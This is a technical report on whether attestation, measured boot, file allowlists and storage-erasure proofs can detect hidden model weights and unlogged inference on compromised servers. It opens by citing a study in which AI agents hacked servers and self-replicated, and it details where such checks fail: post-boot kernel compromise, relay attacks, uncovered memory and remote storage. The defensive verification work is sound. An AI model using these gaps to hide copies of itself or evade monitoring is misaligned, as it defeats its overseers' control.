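# Whether attestation and independent storage accounting can detect hidden model weights on compromised hosts

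## Where model weights and serving records sit, and who can inspect them

Running a large language model on a server requires model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and an inference runtime, the software that loads the weights, answers requests and records what it does. The host is the server itself, including its firmware, operating system, disks, memory and graphics processors (GPUs). Someone who gains control of the runtime, or of the layers of the host beneath it, may be able to keep a second set of weights on the host and leave its use out of the records. This is a practical concern because *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents broke into test servers and started working copies of a model on them.

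Attestation gives an outside party signed evidence of what software a machine loaded. Storage accounting compares a machine's physical capacity with its declared contents plus the space its owner can show is empty. How much either method can prove depends on where the weights and serving records are stored and on whose software supplies the evidence.

### From weight file to log line

At start-up, the runtime copies the contents of a weight file into GPU memory, because the GPUs do the arithmetic. When a request arrives, the runtime splits the text into tokens (roughly, word fragments), has the GPUs compute the reply one token at a time, and sends the reply back.

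vLLM, an open-source runtime, is a fair example of what such software records along the way. According to vLLM's *Metrics*, a page of its documentation, the program keeps totals of finished requests, prompt tokens and generated tokens, along with timings for each stage of a request, and attaches the model's name to every figure. Every five seconds it also prints a line with the number of requests running and waiting and the rate at which it processes tokens. A separate monitoring program can collect the totals, every second if need be, and keep them as a history.

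A full serving log also records which model answered each request, when, and with how many tokens. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a common standard for monitoring data, has fields for the responding model, the input and output token counts, and the server's address. But a runtime doesn't have to write such a log. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* lists logging individual requests as an option that is off by default.

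All these figures come from the runtime itself, so they are weak evidence in an investigation of that runtime. Even the model name is only a label that vLLM takes from its start-up settings, either a serving name the administrator chose or the model's name or path, so it does not show which weights are in memory. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the provider's name is likewise based on the monitoring software's "best knowledge" and may differ from the actual provider.

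Gaps in the record can also have innocent causes, so a missing entry alone is poor evidence of an intrusion. vLLM's totals generally reset to zero when the runtime restarts. According to vLLM's *Logging Configuration*, the settings control how much detail the logs include and whether the runtime writes them at all.

### Where the weights can sit

The size of a set of weights follows from a simple rule, in which a parameter is one learned number:

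size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. Its usual format uses 2 bytes for each parameter, so the weights take up 810 billion bytes. That is about 754 gigabytes in the binary units computers often use for file sizes, which is consistent with the figure of roughly 750 GB from AWS Neuron, Amazon's software kit for its own AI chips. Many operators store weights at lower precision to save memory. The same model needs 405 billion bytes at 1 byte per parameter and about 203 billion at half a byte, with some loss of quality. Anyone checking whether an undeclared copy could fit in a given space has to allow for the smallest usable version, which may be a quarter of the published size.

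Files this large often sit on a local disk and are slow to move. In one AWS Neuron setup, loading the 405-billion-parameter model from disk to the chips takes 15 to 20 minutes.

A host can serve a model without a local weight file, though. SGLang is another open-source runtime, and its *Loading Models from Object Storage* page describes reading weights directly from network storage at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The runtime first saves small configuration files on the host, then streams in the weights as it needs them, without a full local download. vLLM's *Loading models with Run:ai Model Streamer* describes a similar choice between a local folder and network storage. A busy AI server with no weights on its disk may therefore be normal.

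Weights can also be kept in the host's ordinary memory. Without stopping the server, vLLM's *Sleep Mode* copies them there from the GPU, frees the GPU for other work, and copies them back on demand. This lets two models take turns on a GPU that can hold either one but not both, and it avoids reloading from scratch, which vLLM (2025) says takes 30 to 100 seconds or more per switch. A deeper setting discards the weights, so the runtime has to load them again from outside.

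To run at normal speed, a model has to be in GPU memory. Large models often run in slices, with each process loading only its share, so no single GPU has to hold the whole model. Total GPU memory use is a poor guide to what the memory contains, because a runtime usually takes far more than the weights need. A sample configuration in the vLLM documentation gives the runtime 90 per cent of the GPU's memory, and most of what remains of that share after loading the weights goes to a cache of intermediate results for requests in progress.

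An inventory of local disks thus covers one of four places (disk, network storage, host memory, GPU memory), and covers it at one moment.

### How far down a compromise reaches

MITRE ATT&CK's *Rootkit* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, describes programs that hide malware by intercepting the calls an operating system uses to supply information about itself. Such a program can sit among ordinary software, in the kernel (the core of the operating system), in the hypervisor (the layer that divides a physical machine into virtual ones) or in firmware (the hardware's built-in code, which runs first). The deeper the program sits, the fewer monitoring tools the operator can trust.

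| What the intruder controls | Can falsify file listings and free space? | Process list? | GPU usage? | Serving log and totals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime only | No | No | No | Yes, new entries at least |
| Administrator account | Only through altered tools | Only through altered tools | Only through altered tools | Yes, including older entries on the host |
| Kernel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
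| Hypervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it controls access to the GPU | Yes |
| Firmware | Yes | Yes | Yes, above all from the GPU's own firmware | Yes |

If only the runtime is compromised, the kernel still returns correct file listings. An extra weight file on the disk would appear in them, but to notice it, someone would have to check the listings and know which files belong there.

An attacker with an administrator account can also alter the tools used to inspect the host. Rocke, a group in the MITRE catalogue, hid its cryptocurrency-mining software from process lists by changing a library that ordinary programs share. The kernel still returns correct information in such a case, so a clean tool that queries it directly would expose the difference. Attackers tend not to stay at this level, because an administrator can often load new code into the kernel. Some systems accept only kernel code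 with an approved signature, though the US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes this as depending on configuration.

Once the intruder controls the kernel, every report from a program on the host is suspect, including GPU figures, because part of the GPU driver runs in the kernel. MITRE ATT&CK records that Drovorub hid processes, files and network traces from ordinary programs, and that Skidmap faked network and processor statistics so that an infected machine always seemed lightly loaded. Skidmap is the closer parallel to hidden inference because it hid cryptocurrency mining, which also keeps a machine busy for long periods.

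Even if the hypervisor gives a guest system accurate information, the guest can inspect only the disk, memory and devices that the hypervisor presents to it. The guest's reports can therefore be accurate about the virtual machine and still miss everything else on the physical machine.

Firmware can alter the operating system as it loads. Disks and GPUs also have their own firmware, which reports their capacity and use. The group APT28 used LoJax, a rootkit that sat in the firmware that starts the computer. MITRE ATT&CK's *Rootkit* says that intruders can also develop firmware rootkits for attached input and output devices, and that firmware rootkits in general give "nearly full control of the system".

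### Operator and investigator

The operator runs the server day to day and may own all of it, but normally sees it only through software such as a terminal, dashboard or monitoring program. These all draw on the reports in the table, so owning the server does not by itself give the operator a better view of it.

An operator who rents machines can see even less, because someone else owns the hypervisor and firmware. For this reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper on protecting models and user data in the cloud, treats the model owner, data owner and service provider as separate parties. Some providers also restrict their own staff, as Amazon does with its Nitro system, which it designed to keep employees from accessing customers' data. Outsiders find such restrictions hard to check. Even where staff cannot read a virtual machine's contents,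 the provider usually keeps an administrative interface through which it can shut down, copy or reconfigure the machine.

An investigator can also take the disks out and read them on a clean machine, boot the host from their own media, cut the network, or read meters that the host does not control, such as a power meter or the traffic counter on a network switch. Switching the host off or cutting its network interrupts service. Switching it off also clears its ordinary memory and GPU memory, so weights held only there are lost along with the evidence of them. Cutting the network leaves remote storage untouched, so the investigator must examine that separately. For a rented machine, most of these steps need the provider's help.

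### Trusted boot, attestation and protected memory

An operator who cannot send in an investigator needs evidence that the compromised software did not produce. This evidence usually comes from a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component, often a separate chip, that stores measurements and signs reports of them. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of software or data, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the original does. According to SUSE's (2025) guide to the attestation tool Keylime, a typical TPM has 24 registers for each type of hash, and software can update a register only by irreversibly combining the new measurement with the old value. A program that starts late therefore cannot erase the trace of one that started earlier.

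In a measured boot, each stage of start-up records a measurement of the next stage before running it, but does not block anything. In a secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next and refuses to launch software that fails the check. The NSA guidance warns administrators not to assume that a machine with one of these protections has the other. It also points out that secure boot works locally and cannot by itself prove its state to an outside party, although a TPM can record the secure-boot settings and include them in a signed report. Machines infected with the BlackLotus malware, for example, still indicated that secure boot was active and enforcing, even though the later stages of start-up had lost access to the lists of allowed and forbidden software. SUSE notes that TPM use is off by default and that no measured boot takes place until someone enables it.

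In attestation, a machine (the prover) sends a report of its measurements, signed by its TPM, to another party (the verifier), which compares them with the values it expects. An intruder in the kernel can withhold the report or feed the TPM false measurements from then on, but cannot forge the signature or undo earlier entries, provided the TPM and its key are sound. Runtime attestation repeats this exchange while the system is running. On Linux it relies on the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel that hashes files when programs open or execute them and keeps a list of the results. In the Keylime setup that SUSE describes, the verifier treats a machine as unsafe if this list contains an unapproved file.

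A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a machine whose memory the hardware protects from access by everything else on the host, including the kernel. It can also produce signed evidence of the code inside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend TEEs for secrecy, so that a model owner can run weights on a provider's machines without revealing them, and users can hide their prompts from both the owner and the provider. Using a GPU complicates this, because weights and prompts have to move to it from the main processor. Either the GPU has its own protection and receives the data encrypted, or the system treats the GPU as an extension of the processor's TEE. This secrecy also makes hidden weights harder to detect, because the operator's tools cannot read the memory inside a TEE either.

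### Three claims about a host

A host can provide evidence that an approved model is present by showing that it loaded a file whose hash matches the verifier's hash of the approved weights. Because this claim concerns a single item, one sound measurement can largely settle it.

The absence claim, that the machine has no weights other than the approved model's, is much broader than the claim that the approved model is present. Evidence for it has to cover every place on the machine that could hold weights and any remote storage from which the machine could fetch them. A second model in an uncovered place does not change the approved model's measurement, so repeating that measurement cannot reveal it.

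A separate question is whether the serving log is complete, meaning that it includes every request answered by any model on the host. Even a host whose only model is the approved one can have an incomplete log if the runtime answers some requests without recording them. A perfect log from the approved runtime would also omit requests answered by a second runtime, so establishing completeness for the whole host requires either first proving that there is no second runtime or measuring the host's activity from outside.

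## Theory: what trusted boot and attestation prove

A signed report from a TPM is good evidence of which software a machine launched at startup. Whether it can also support the absence claim depends on what it contains, so this section follows a report from power-on to the verifier's decision.

### How a measured boot builds its record

The first code to run on a server is a small piece of firmware known as the root of trust for measurement. Nothing measures this code before it runs, so the verifier has to trust it. *Subverting Linux' Integrity Measurement Architecture* describes five steps that each stage follows from then on. The stage does its own work, hashes the next stage, adds that hash to an event log, sends it to the TPM, and only then hands over control. A typical chain runs from the firmware to the boot loader to the kernel. Because the hash reaches the TPM before the new stage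 starts, malicious code in that stage runs too late to keep itself out of the record.

The TPM's registers are known as platform configuration registers (PCRs). To add a measurement to one, as Osborn and Challener (2013) explain, the TPM computes

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

where H is a hash function and || means joining two values end to end. Suppose a register starts at zero and the machine measures its firmware (f), boot loader (l) and kernel (k) in turn:

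R1 = H(0 || f)

R2 = H(R1 || l)

R3 = H(R2 || k)

The final value, R3, depends on all three measurements and their order. Only a restart clears the register, so if the machine had launched a different kernel, an intruder who wanted to restore R3 would have to find an input that makes the hash function produce exactly that value. This is infeasible with a sound hash function.

Real machines spread their measurements over several registers (PCRs). Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay describe the usual arrangement in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*. Their guide covers routers and switches, but the layout generalises one that PC firmware uses. PCRs 0 and 1 cover the firmware and its settings, 2 and 3 cover add-in devices, 4 and 5 cover the operating system's loader, and 7 covers the secure-boot policy. The loader records its own measurements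 in 8 and 9, and the running operating system uses 10. One register may combine thousands of measurements. The measurements all concern code, configuration or credentials such as public keys, not ordinary stored data.

### Challenge, signature and log replay

A final register value is just a string of bits, so the verifier also needs the event log to work out what went into it. The exchange goes like this:

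1. The verifier sends the host a fresh random number (a nonce) and names the registers it wants.
2. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The signed result is called a quote.
3. Software on the host sends back the quote and the event log.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. A quote saved from an earlier exchange would contain the wrong nonce.
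5. The verifier replays the log, starting from the initial register value and repeating the extension formula for every entry. If the result differs from the signed value, the log is incomplete or altered.
6. The verifier compares the entries with its reference values, which are the hashes of approved software.

Even if the software that delivers the quote and log is compromised, the verifier can detect changes to either one, because an altered quote fails its signature check and an altered log no longer replays to the values in the quote. The software could also withhold them, so a sensible verifier treats a missing response as a failure.

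Replay can show that nobody changed an entry after the TPM received it, but not that the entry was true. According to Keylime's *Attestation Security*, part of the documentation for the attestation tool, the TPM doesn't check log entries against what happened during boot. It also doesn't check which program is sending it a measurement. The verifier trusts the entry for the kernel because it trusts the boot loader that made it, and it trusts the boot loader because of the entry the firmware made for it, and so on back to the first stage.

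### Who produces the evidence and who acts on it

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), better known as RFC 9334, gives the standard names for the parties. An attester, or prover, produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises the evidence and issues a result. A relying party uses that result to make a decision.

In a check for hidden weights, the host is the attester, and the verifier should be a separate machine that the intruder doesn't control. The relying party might be an auditor or a customer deciding whether to send data. It could also be a key server that releases the key to an encrypted model only to a host that passes, a use Birkholz and colleagues describe. The verifier needs an endorser, usually the manufacturer, to vouch in advance for the TPM and its key, and a reference value provider, often the software supplier, to publish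 the expected hashes.

Evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. The attester can send it and show the verifier's result to relying parties, or a relying party can forward the evidence to the verifier. An investigator would probably want the evidence checked afresh each time, since a host can keep an earlier result and present it again later.

RFC 9334 also divides the attester into a part that measures and a part that is measured, and requires enough isolation between them that the measured part cannot tamper with the measuring part. A TPM alone does not count as the measuring part, because it relies on other software to collect measurements and send them to it. This separation works well during boot, since each stage measures the next one before the next one runs. After boot, the kernel does the measuring, and nothing in the boot chain continues to check the kernel.

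### The guarantee and its assumptions

If a report passes every check, the verifier can conclude that since its last restart this machine launched the software listed in the log, and that this software matches approved versions. This conclusion depends on four assumptions.

The first is a sound signing key, known only to a genuine TPM. For a physical chip, the manufacturer's certificate supports this. According to Keylime, virtual TPMs, which cloud providers implement in software, have no certification programme, so a customer typically has only the provider's word that one behaves correctly. The hash function must also be sound. Fedorkow and colleagues recommend version 2.0 of the TPM standard because version 1.2 uses only SHA-1, and researchers have found ways to make two different inputs produce the same SHA-1 hash.

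The verifier also needs a trustworthy first stage, which a TPM doesn't guarantee. In *Problems with the Static Root of Trust for Measurement*, Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues examined the measuring code in a Dell Latitude E6400 laptop and found that it did not meet all the specification's requirements. This is one fairly old product, but buyers of newer machines rarely examine this code themselves.

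The reference values have to be complete and correct. If some are missing, a healthy machine will produce entries the verifier doesn't recognise, and staff may get used to ignoring them. Completeness is manageable for early boot, which runs once in a fixed order and so has one expected result. It gets harder once the operating system is running, when thousands of files may enter the log in an unpredictable order. Correctness matters because a matching hash offers no protection if someone tampered with the approved software before the supplier hashed it. Secure boot may also accept an outdated, vulnerable boot loader that still has a valid signature, so Keylime recommends checking the loader's hash against a current list.

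The remaining assumption is that the report comes from the machine in question, and it is easy to overlook.

### Tying the report to one machine

Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* pointed out that there was no standard way to establish trust in the TPM of a particular computer, and named the resulting problem the cuckoo attack. In this attack, also known as the relay problem, a compromised machine passes the verifier's challenge to another machine with a genuine TPM and suitable software, then returns that machine's answer. The signature is valid, the nonce is fresh and the log replays correctly, but the report describes the wrong machine. Issuing challenges more often does not prevent the attack.

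One remedy is to check that the TPM is physically close to the verifier, as *Catching the Cuckoo* (Fink, Sherman and colleagues, 2011) proposes. That suits someone standing at a public terminal better than an operator with servers in another city. For equipment in data centres, Fedorkow and colleagues rely on certificates instead. The manufacturer gives each device an identity key and a separate attestation key, and puts the same serial number in both certificates. The verifier uses the identity key to confirm that its encrypted connection ends at the right device, then checks that the certificate for the key behind the quote has the same serial number. A quote borrowed from another machine would fail this check. This still depends on physical security, because if someone moves a TPM into a counterfeit device, the counterfeit's reports may look just like those of the original.

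Operators can't assume that their tools make this link. By default, Keylime does not verify which named server a TPM belongs to. By design, the TPM's certificate contains no information about the machine it is installed in, so the owner has to confirm the match separately or keep an inventory of keys. In the cloud, a malicious hypervisor could copy a virtual machine along with its virtual TPM, so the verifier also has to tie each quote to one instance.

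A TPM identifies the server but not necessarily the GPUs doing the work. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried to identify a GPU by measuring how long each of its processing units takes to reach different places in memory. The resulting pattern can serve as a fingerprint. On one RTX 5090, the pattern barely changed during six hours at full load, with a correlation of at least 0.9997 between later readings and the first. The method also distinguished that GPU from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100 per cent accuracy, but these are different products, and a rack usually contains many units of the same one. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their comparison does not establish that the method can distinguish units of the same product, and they cite earlier work for that claim. They also note that a host can refuse to run the test.

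### Two servers with the same report

Suppose all four assumptions hold. Servers A and B have identical hardware, firmware, settings and disk layouts, and both boot the same approved image. Each has a data partition that the boot process does not measure. On server B, that partition also contains a 119 GB file of undeclared model weights. That file could hold about 60 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, or 238 billion at half a byte each.

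In the simplified boot above, both servers measure the same firmware, loader and kernel:

Server A: H(H(H(0 || f) || l) || k) = R3

Server B: H(H(H(0 || f) || l) || k) = R3

The quotes have different nonces, keys and signatures, but the register values and event logs are the same, so both servers pass. The calculation of R3 does not include the 119 GB file, so deleting or changing the file would leave R3 unchanged. Therefore no choice of reference values can distinguish A from B, and neither can rebooting the servers and checking again.

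Fedorkow and colleagues describe the goal of attestation as assuring an administrator that a device's configuration and software were authentic and unmodified when it started. By design, it does not cover the data partition. Measurement only works for things that should stay the same, and a data partition changes constantly as the server writes logs and temporary files. If the firmware hashed the whole partition at every boot, the result would differ each time and from one server to the next, so the verifier would have nothing to compare it with. A hash also doesn't show how much changed, so one new line in a log file would cause the same mismatch as 119 GB of weights.

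For a similar reason, an ordinary boot report doesn't even show that the *approved* model is present. The runtime loads the model's weights after the kernel has started, when the boot measurements are already finished. Covering the weights requires extending the record, for instance with the Linux kernel's IMA. With a suitable policy, IMA would add server B's extra file to the log when a program opened it, but until then the two servers would still look the same.

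### The gap between measurement and use

A nonce shows that the TPM signed the quote recently, but the measurements inside may be much older. If a server has been running for 90 days, a quote requested this morning is a new signature on 90-day-old boot hashes. RFC 9334 notes that a nonce cannot show how much time passed between taking a measurement and collecting it. No protocol can remove the gap entirely, because a machine's state might change immediately after it produces its evidence.

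*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) observes that a system can pass its check at boot and later load unauthorised code or acquire a kernel rootkit, which a one-off check would not reveal. The same problem, which computer scientists call time of check to time of use, exists for individual files. Bohling and colleagues showed that after IMA hashes a file on one read, a malicious disk can supply different contents on a later read.

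The obvious response is to attest more often. How much this helps depends on the evidence.

Checking boot registers repeatedly adds very little, because they do not change until the next restart. A verifier that requests them every hour learns only that the server is still in an approved boot session or has restarted into another one.

A running log like IMA's keeps its entries until the machine restarts, so a verifier that checks more often finds events sooner but mostly doesn't find more of them. The exception is an event shortly before a restart, which may be lost before the verifier requests the log.

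Frequency matters most for snapshots, such as a scan of the kernel's memory or a list of running processes. A snapshot covers only what is there at that moment. If scans happen every T minutes and an undeclared model runs for d minutes, starting at a random time, then the chance that at least one scan takes place during the run is

d / T, up to a maximum of 1

A ten-minute run has a one-in-six chance of overlapping an hourly scan, and is certain to overlap one if scans happen every ten minutes. To detect the run, the scan must also examine the right part of the machine and recognise what it finds.

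Spina and colleagues propose combining these kinds of evidence for workloads inside TEEs. Their framework has one layer for the hardware and firmware, one for the approved software, and one for the system's behaviour while it runs. The last layer includes kernel integrity, process activity and network behaviour, according to *Continuous Remote Attestation for the AI Era*, a page from Invary, one of the companies involved. A kernel check can involve gigabytes of memory, too much to send to an outside verifier every few minutes, so the framework evaluates the evidence inside the protected environment or next to it and sends out only a signed pass, alert or fail. This saves bandwidth and protects private data, but the outside verifier cannot examine the raw evidence and has to trust that an intruder in the kernel could not influence the result. The framework is still a draft, and MITRE invited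 comments on it until 31 August 2026 on its *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* page.

More frequent checks shorten the time gap but do not expand what the evidence covers. Boot reports from servers A and B would still match even if the verifier collected them every second.

### When the approved software refuses unlisted files

Despite the example of the two servers, a boot report can give indirect evidence about files that were never measured. The report identifies the software that a server launched, and that software's code determines what it will do. If the approved kernel blocks programs from reading any file that isn't on an approved list, Server B may still have its extra 119 GB, but no program running under that kernel can load them.

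The full argument has four premises:

1. The boot report shows that the server loaded a particular kernel, along with its settings and an approved list of files (an allowlist).
2. The kernel checks every file before a program reads it and blocks any that are not on the list.
3. Programs on the host have no way to obtain weights except by reading files through this kernel.
4. The kernel has run unaltered since boot.

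It follows that no program under this kernel has loaded undeclared weights since the server started. The argument is valid, and it shows that something did not happen, which measured boot alone cannot do. However, undeclared weights could still be on the disk, unused.

The tools for the second premise exist. Bohling and colleagues describe IMA's appraisal feature, which compares a file's hash with a known good value and can deny access if they differ. It also accepts digital signatures in place of stored hashes. Signatures are the better choice here, since an intruder with an administrator account might be able to replace a stored hash but could not sign a new file without the private key, which the operator can keep on another machine. IMA's built-in policy for blocking files is narrower than the argument needs, because it covers only kernel modules, programs, and files that the administrator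 account opens. Weights are data, and the runtime may well use an ordinary account, so the operator would have to extend the policy to data files that any account opens.

Verified read-only storage complements an allowlist. The operator divides a volume into small blocks, hashes each one, then hashes groups of those hashes, and continues until a single value remains. If the measured boot settings include that value, it fixes the contents of the whole volume. The kernel can then check each block whenever it reads it from the disk, so it would detect a disk that returned different data on a later read. The 810-billion-byte version of Llama 3.1 405B has about 198 million blocks of 4,096 bytes, and with 32-byte hashes the whole structure adds about 6.4 billion bytes, or less than 1 per cent. The check can also show that the volume holds the approved weights.

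The third premise is harder to satisfy. Some runtimes can stream weights from network storage, so a rule about files also needs a rule about network connections. Bohling and colleagues list other inputs that IMA does not measure, including data that a program receives directly from another program. Servers also need writable space for logs and temporary files, whose contents can't be listed in advance. The operator can limit the size of that space, which changes the claim from "no hidden weights" to "no hidden weights above a certain size". With 10 GB of writable storage, for instance, unlisted files on the disk could hold at most 20 billion parameters at half a byte each. Ordinary memory needs a similar limit, and an AI server usually has much more than 10 GB of it.

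The argument does not cover anything beneath the kernel, because a hypervisor or a device's firmware can use the hardware without going through the guest system's kernel.

### If an intruder takes over the kernel after boot

The argument is weakest at the fourth premise, which concerns the whole period since boot, because the boot report covers only the start. An intruder could exploit a flaw in the approved kernel to take control three days after the server starts. The intruder would then control the parts of the system that enforce the allowlist and check the read-only volume. The boot registers would keep their old, correct values, so when the verifier next requests a quote, the TPM would sign those values with the new nonce and the server would pass.

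| Period | Boot report | Absence claim for programs under the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| From start-up to the compromise | Approved kernel and allowlist | Holds, if the other premises do |
| After the compromise | Same values as before | No longer has support |
| After a restart with intact firmware | Approved kernel and allowlist again | Holds until another compromise |

The verifier can't use the boot report to tell the first two rows apart. Without other evidence of when the compromise happened, it can't determine when the claim stopped being reliable.

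If the attack began with an unapproved program that IMA recorded, the entry remains until the next restart, but an attack that happens entirely in memory may leave no entry. Fedorkow and colleagues exclude continuous memory checking from the scope of their guide and describe it as a problem many researchers are still working on. An investigator can also remove the disks and recompute the read-only volume's hashes on a clean machine. This would show whether the approved files are intact, but not whether the server had been using other files.

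Restarting the server loads a clean copy of the approved kernel, provided the firmware is sound. RFC 9334 describes a timer in protected hardware that forces a restart when it stops receiving fresh, satisfactory attestation results. A compromised kernel whose boot report still passes would not trigger the timer, so the operator would need to schedule restarts regardless of the results. If loading a large model takes 20 minutes, as in one earlier example, a daily restart would take up about 1.4 per cent of the server's time and end each compromise of the kernel within a day. But the restarted kernel would still have the flaw that let the intruder in, so until the operator fixes it, the intruder may be able to return within minutes.

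A more lasting answer is to enforce the allowlist from a layer that the kernel cannot alter. In Spina and colleagues' framework, the component that evaluates the evidence can run at a higher privilege level than the kernel it examines. If the allowlist were enforced from there too, an intruder who controlled only the kernel could not switch it off. The fourth premise would then apply to the more privileged layer. That layer can be much smaller than a full kernel and so easier to review, but if an intruder compromises it after boot, the verifier will again have a valid report about software that is no longer running as measured.

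## Theory: what storage accounting and proofs of erasure prove

Server B in the earlier example passed its boot check with 119 GB of undeclared weights on its data partition. Storage accounting starts from the disk's fixed size. If a verifier can account for the whole disk, there is no room left for the file.

### The storage balance

For any store, whether a disk, host memory or GPU memory:

physical capacity = declared contents + space shown to be empty + reserved space + hidden data

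Reserved space is the part that the hardware or the checking software keeps for its own use. Using an initial for each term,

H = C − D − E − R

The verifier can't measure H directly and has to find it by subtraction, so errors in the other terms carry over into it. If the verifier knows C to within u_C, D to within u_D, and so on, the true H can exceed the calculated one by as much as

u_C + u_D + u_E + u_R

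Suppose server B has 30.72 TB of disks and the terms seem to balance exactly, so the calculated H is zero. The 119 GB file takes up 0.387 per cent of that capacity. To rule out the file, the verifier has to keep the four uncertainties below 119 GB in total. A 1 per cent error in the capacity alone would be 307 GB, enough room for two such files.

The sources of the figures matter as much as their precision. A kernel under an intruder's control could report 20 TB of files and 10.72 TB of free space when 119 GB of that "free" space is in use. The kernel can make these figures add up whatever the disks contain, because it supplies all of them, so each one needs evidence from a source other than the kernel.

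| Term | What the host reports | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Physical capacity | Drive and memory sizes | Physical inspection, checked against the manufacturer's specifications |
| Declared contents | File listing | Files read on a clean machine and hashed against reference copies |
| Empty space | Free-space counter | Proof of secure erasure |
| Reserved space | The drive's description of itself | Manufacturer's specifications, examination of the drive |

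*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report on how rules for large-scale AI could be verified, suggests that operators declare, when they load a workload, which memory locations will hold the model weights, training data and usage data. A verifier could then test the declaration location by location. However, the scheme relies on system software that secure boot has approved to enforce the rules, so a kernel compromise after boot would undermine the declarations just as it undermines an allowlist.

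Empty space is the hardest term to check from a distance, because it contains nothing to hash.

### Filling the store with random data

A proof of secure erasure gets round this by putting something in the empty space. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, introduced the idea for small devices such as wireless sensors. Their basic protocol has four steps:

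1. The verifier sends n random bits, where n is the size of the device's writable memory, and the device stores them.
2. The device sends all n bits back.
3. The verifier sends the software that the device should run.
4. The device confirms that it has received it.

The data have to be random so that the device cannot compress them. Suppose the device keeps b bits of hidden data. It then has n − b bits left for the verifier's string, and those can be in 2^(n−b) different states, whereas the verifier chose from 2^n strings. The chance that the device can return the whole string is therefore at most

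2^(n−b) / 2^n = 2^(−b)

With just 10 hidden bits, this chance is less than one in a thousand. For server B's file, b is 952 billion. A faster processor or a better algorithm would not help the device, which is why Perito and Tsudik call this version's security unconditional.

The protocol rests on physical assumptions: the memory has a fixed size, the intruder has changed only software, and the device gets no outside help during the exchange. Perito and Tsudik remark that no software-based attestation can withstand hardware changes in general. This is because a correct reply proves that the machine has at least n bits of memory, but not that it has no more. The reply would be just as correct if someone had fitted an undeclared second drive, so somebody has to open the case to check for one.

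The protocol also removes hidden data without revealing whether there was any, so an investigator who wants evidence has to copy the disks and the serving log first. For the same reason, a successful erasure supports the absence claim only from that moment on and doesn't show what the server did earlier.

A proof of erasure can also install new software. In a refinement by Perito and Tsudik, the verifier encrypts the software and uses the result as the random data, since well-encrypted data is indistinguishable from random data to anyone without the key. Once the device has shown that it stored everything, the verifier releases the key and the device decrypts the software in place. On an AI server, the encrypted data could include the approved weights. The exchange would then support the claims that the approved model is present and that the filled space contains nothing else.

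Returning every bit doubles the traffic, so Perito and Tsudik also use a shorter reply, a message authentication code, which is a kind of hash that needs a key. The key is the last part of the transmission, so the device has to store everything else before it can start the calculation. With an ordinary hash, the device could do the calculation as the data arrived and store none of it. On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the random data took about 59 seconds and computing the code took between 28 and 95 seconds, depending on the algorithm.

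The program that does all this needs memory of its own, which it cannot overwrite while running. The basic version for the sensor needed about 11 KB for program code, which the protocol places in read-only memory, and 200 bytes of working memory. A server's drivers and operating system need far more, and all of it counts toward the reserved-space term.

### Checking a sample of blocks

The verifier can also ask for a random sample of blocks. If hidden data has displaced a fraction f of them, and the verifier requests k blocks at random after the fill, the probability of requesting at least one missing block is

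1 − (1 − f)^k

Perito and Tsudik took this formula from work on checking files held by storage providers. In their example, 1 per cent of the blocks are missing and the verifier checks 512. They give the detection probability as 99.94 per cent, but the formula yields about 99.4 per cent.

For server B, f = 119 / 30,720 = 0.00387. The number of challenges needed for a 99 per cent chance of detection is

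k = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − 0.00387) ≈ 1,187

With blocks of 4,096 bytes, the replies come to less than 5 MB, compared with 30.72 TB for returning everything. Filling the disks dominates the time. At 12.5 GB/s, the full speed of a 100-gigabit network link, it takes

30,720 GB / 12.5 GB/s ≈ 2,458 seconds, or about 41 minutes

This is a best case. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* found in practical tests that a drive's sustained write speed can fall far below its advertised speed.

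The formula treats each block as either stored or missing. A host might do something less tidy, such as keeping partial information about every block. Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, proved a bound that covers any use of the available memory. If the store has m blocks of w bits each and the host keeps y bits for itself, its chance of passing r challenges is at most roughly

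(1 − (y − m − w) / (w × m))^r

plus a term that is negligible for blocks of this size. On server B, this lowers the guaranteed share of bad blocks from 0.387 to 0.384 per cent and raises the number of challenges from 1,187 to 1,196. Sampling therefore costs very little certainty. The bigger risks are that the host can produce missing blocks some other way, or that the fill missed part of the machine.

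### Data that the host cannot regenerate

An operator with thousands of servers may not want to send 30.72 TB to each. The verifier could instead send a short random seed that each host expands into enough data to fill its disks. But with an ordinary random-number generator, this would prove almost nothing, because the host could keep only the seed, which is a few dozen bytes, and regenerate any block when the verifier asked for it.

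Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs (2010), in *One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions*, proposed a way to reduce communication without creating this loophole. They designed hash functions that a machine cannot compute with a given amount of storage but can compute with slightly more. A correct result then shows that the machine used more than that amount, even though the verifier sent only a short message. According to Bursuc and colleagues, the erasure protocol from this line of work requires part of a secret key to stay hidden from the attacker, which is hard to guarantee on a compromised host. They also discuss a later protocol by Karvelas and Kiayias, whose proof guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. Karame and Li (2015), in *Secure erasure and code update in legacy sensors*, noted that the existing protocols still took considerable time and energy on older sensors.

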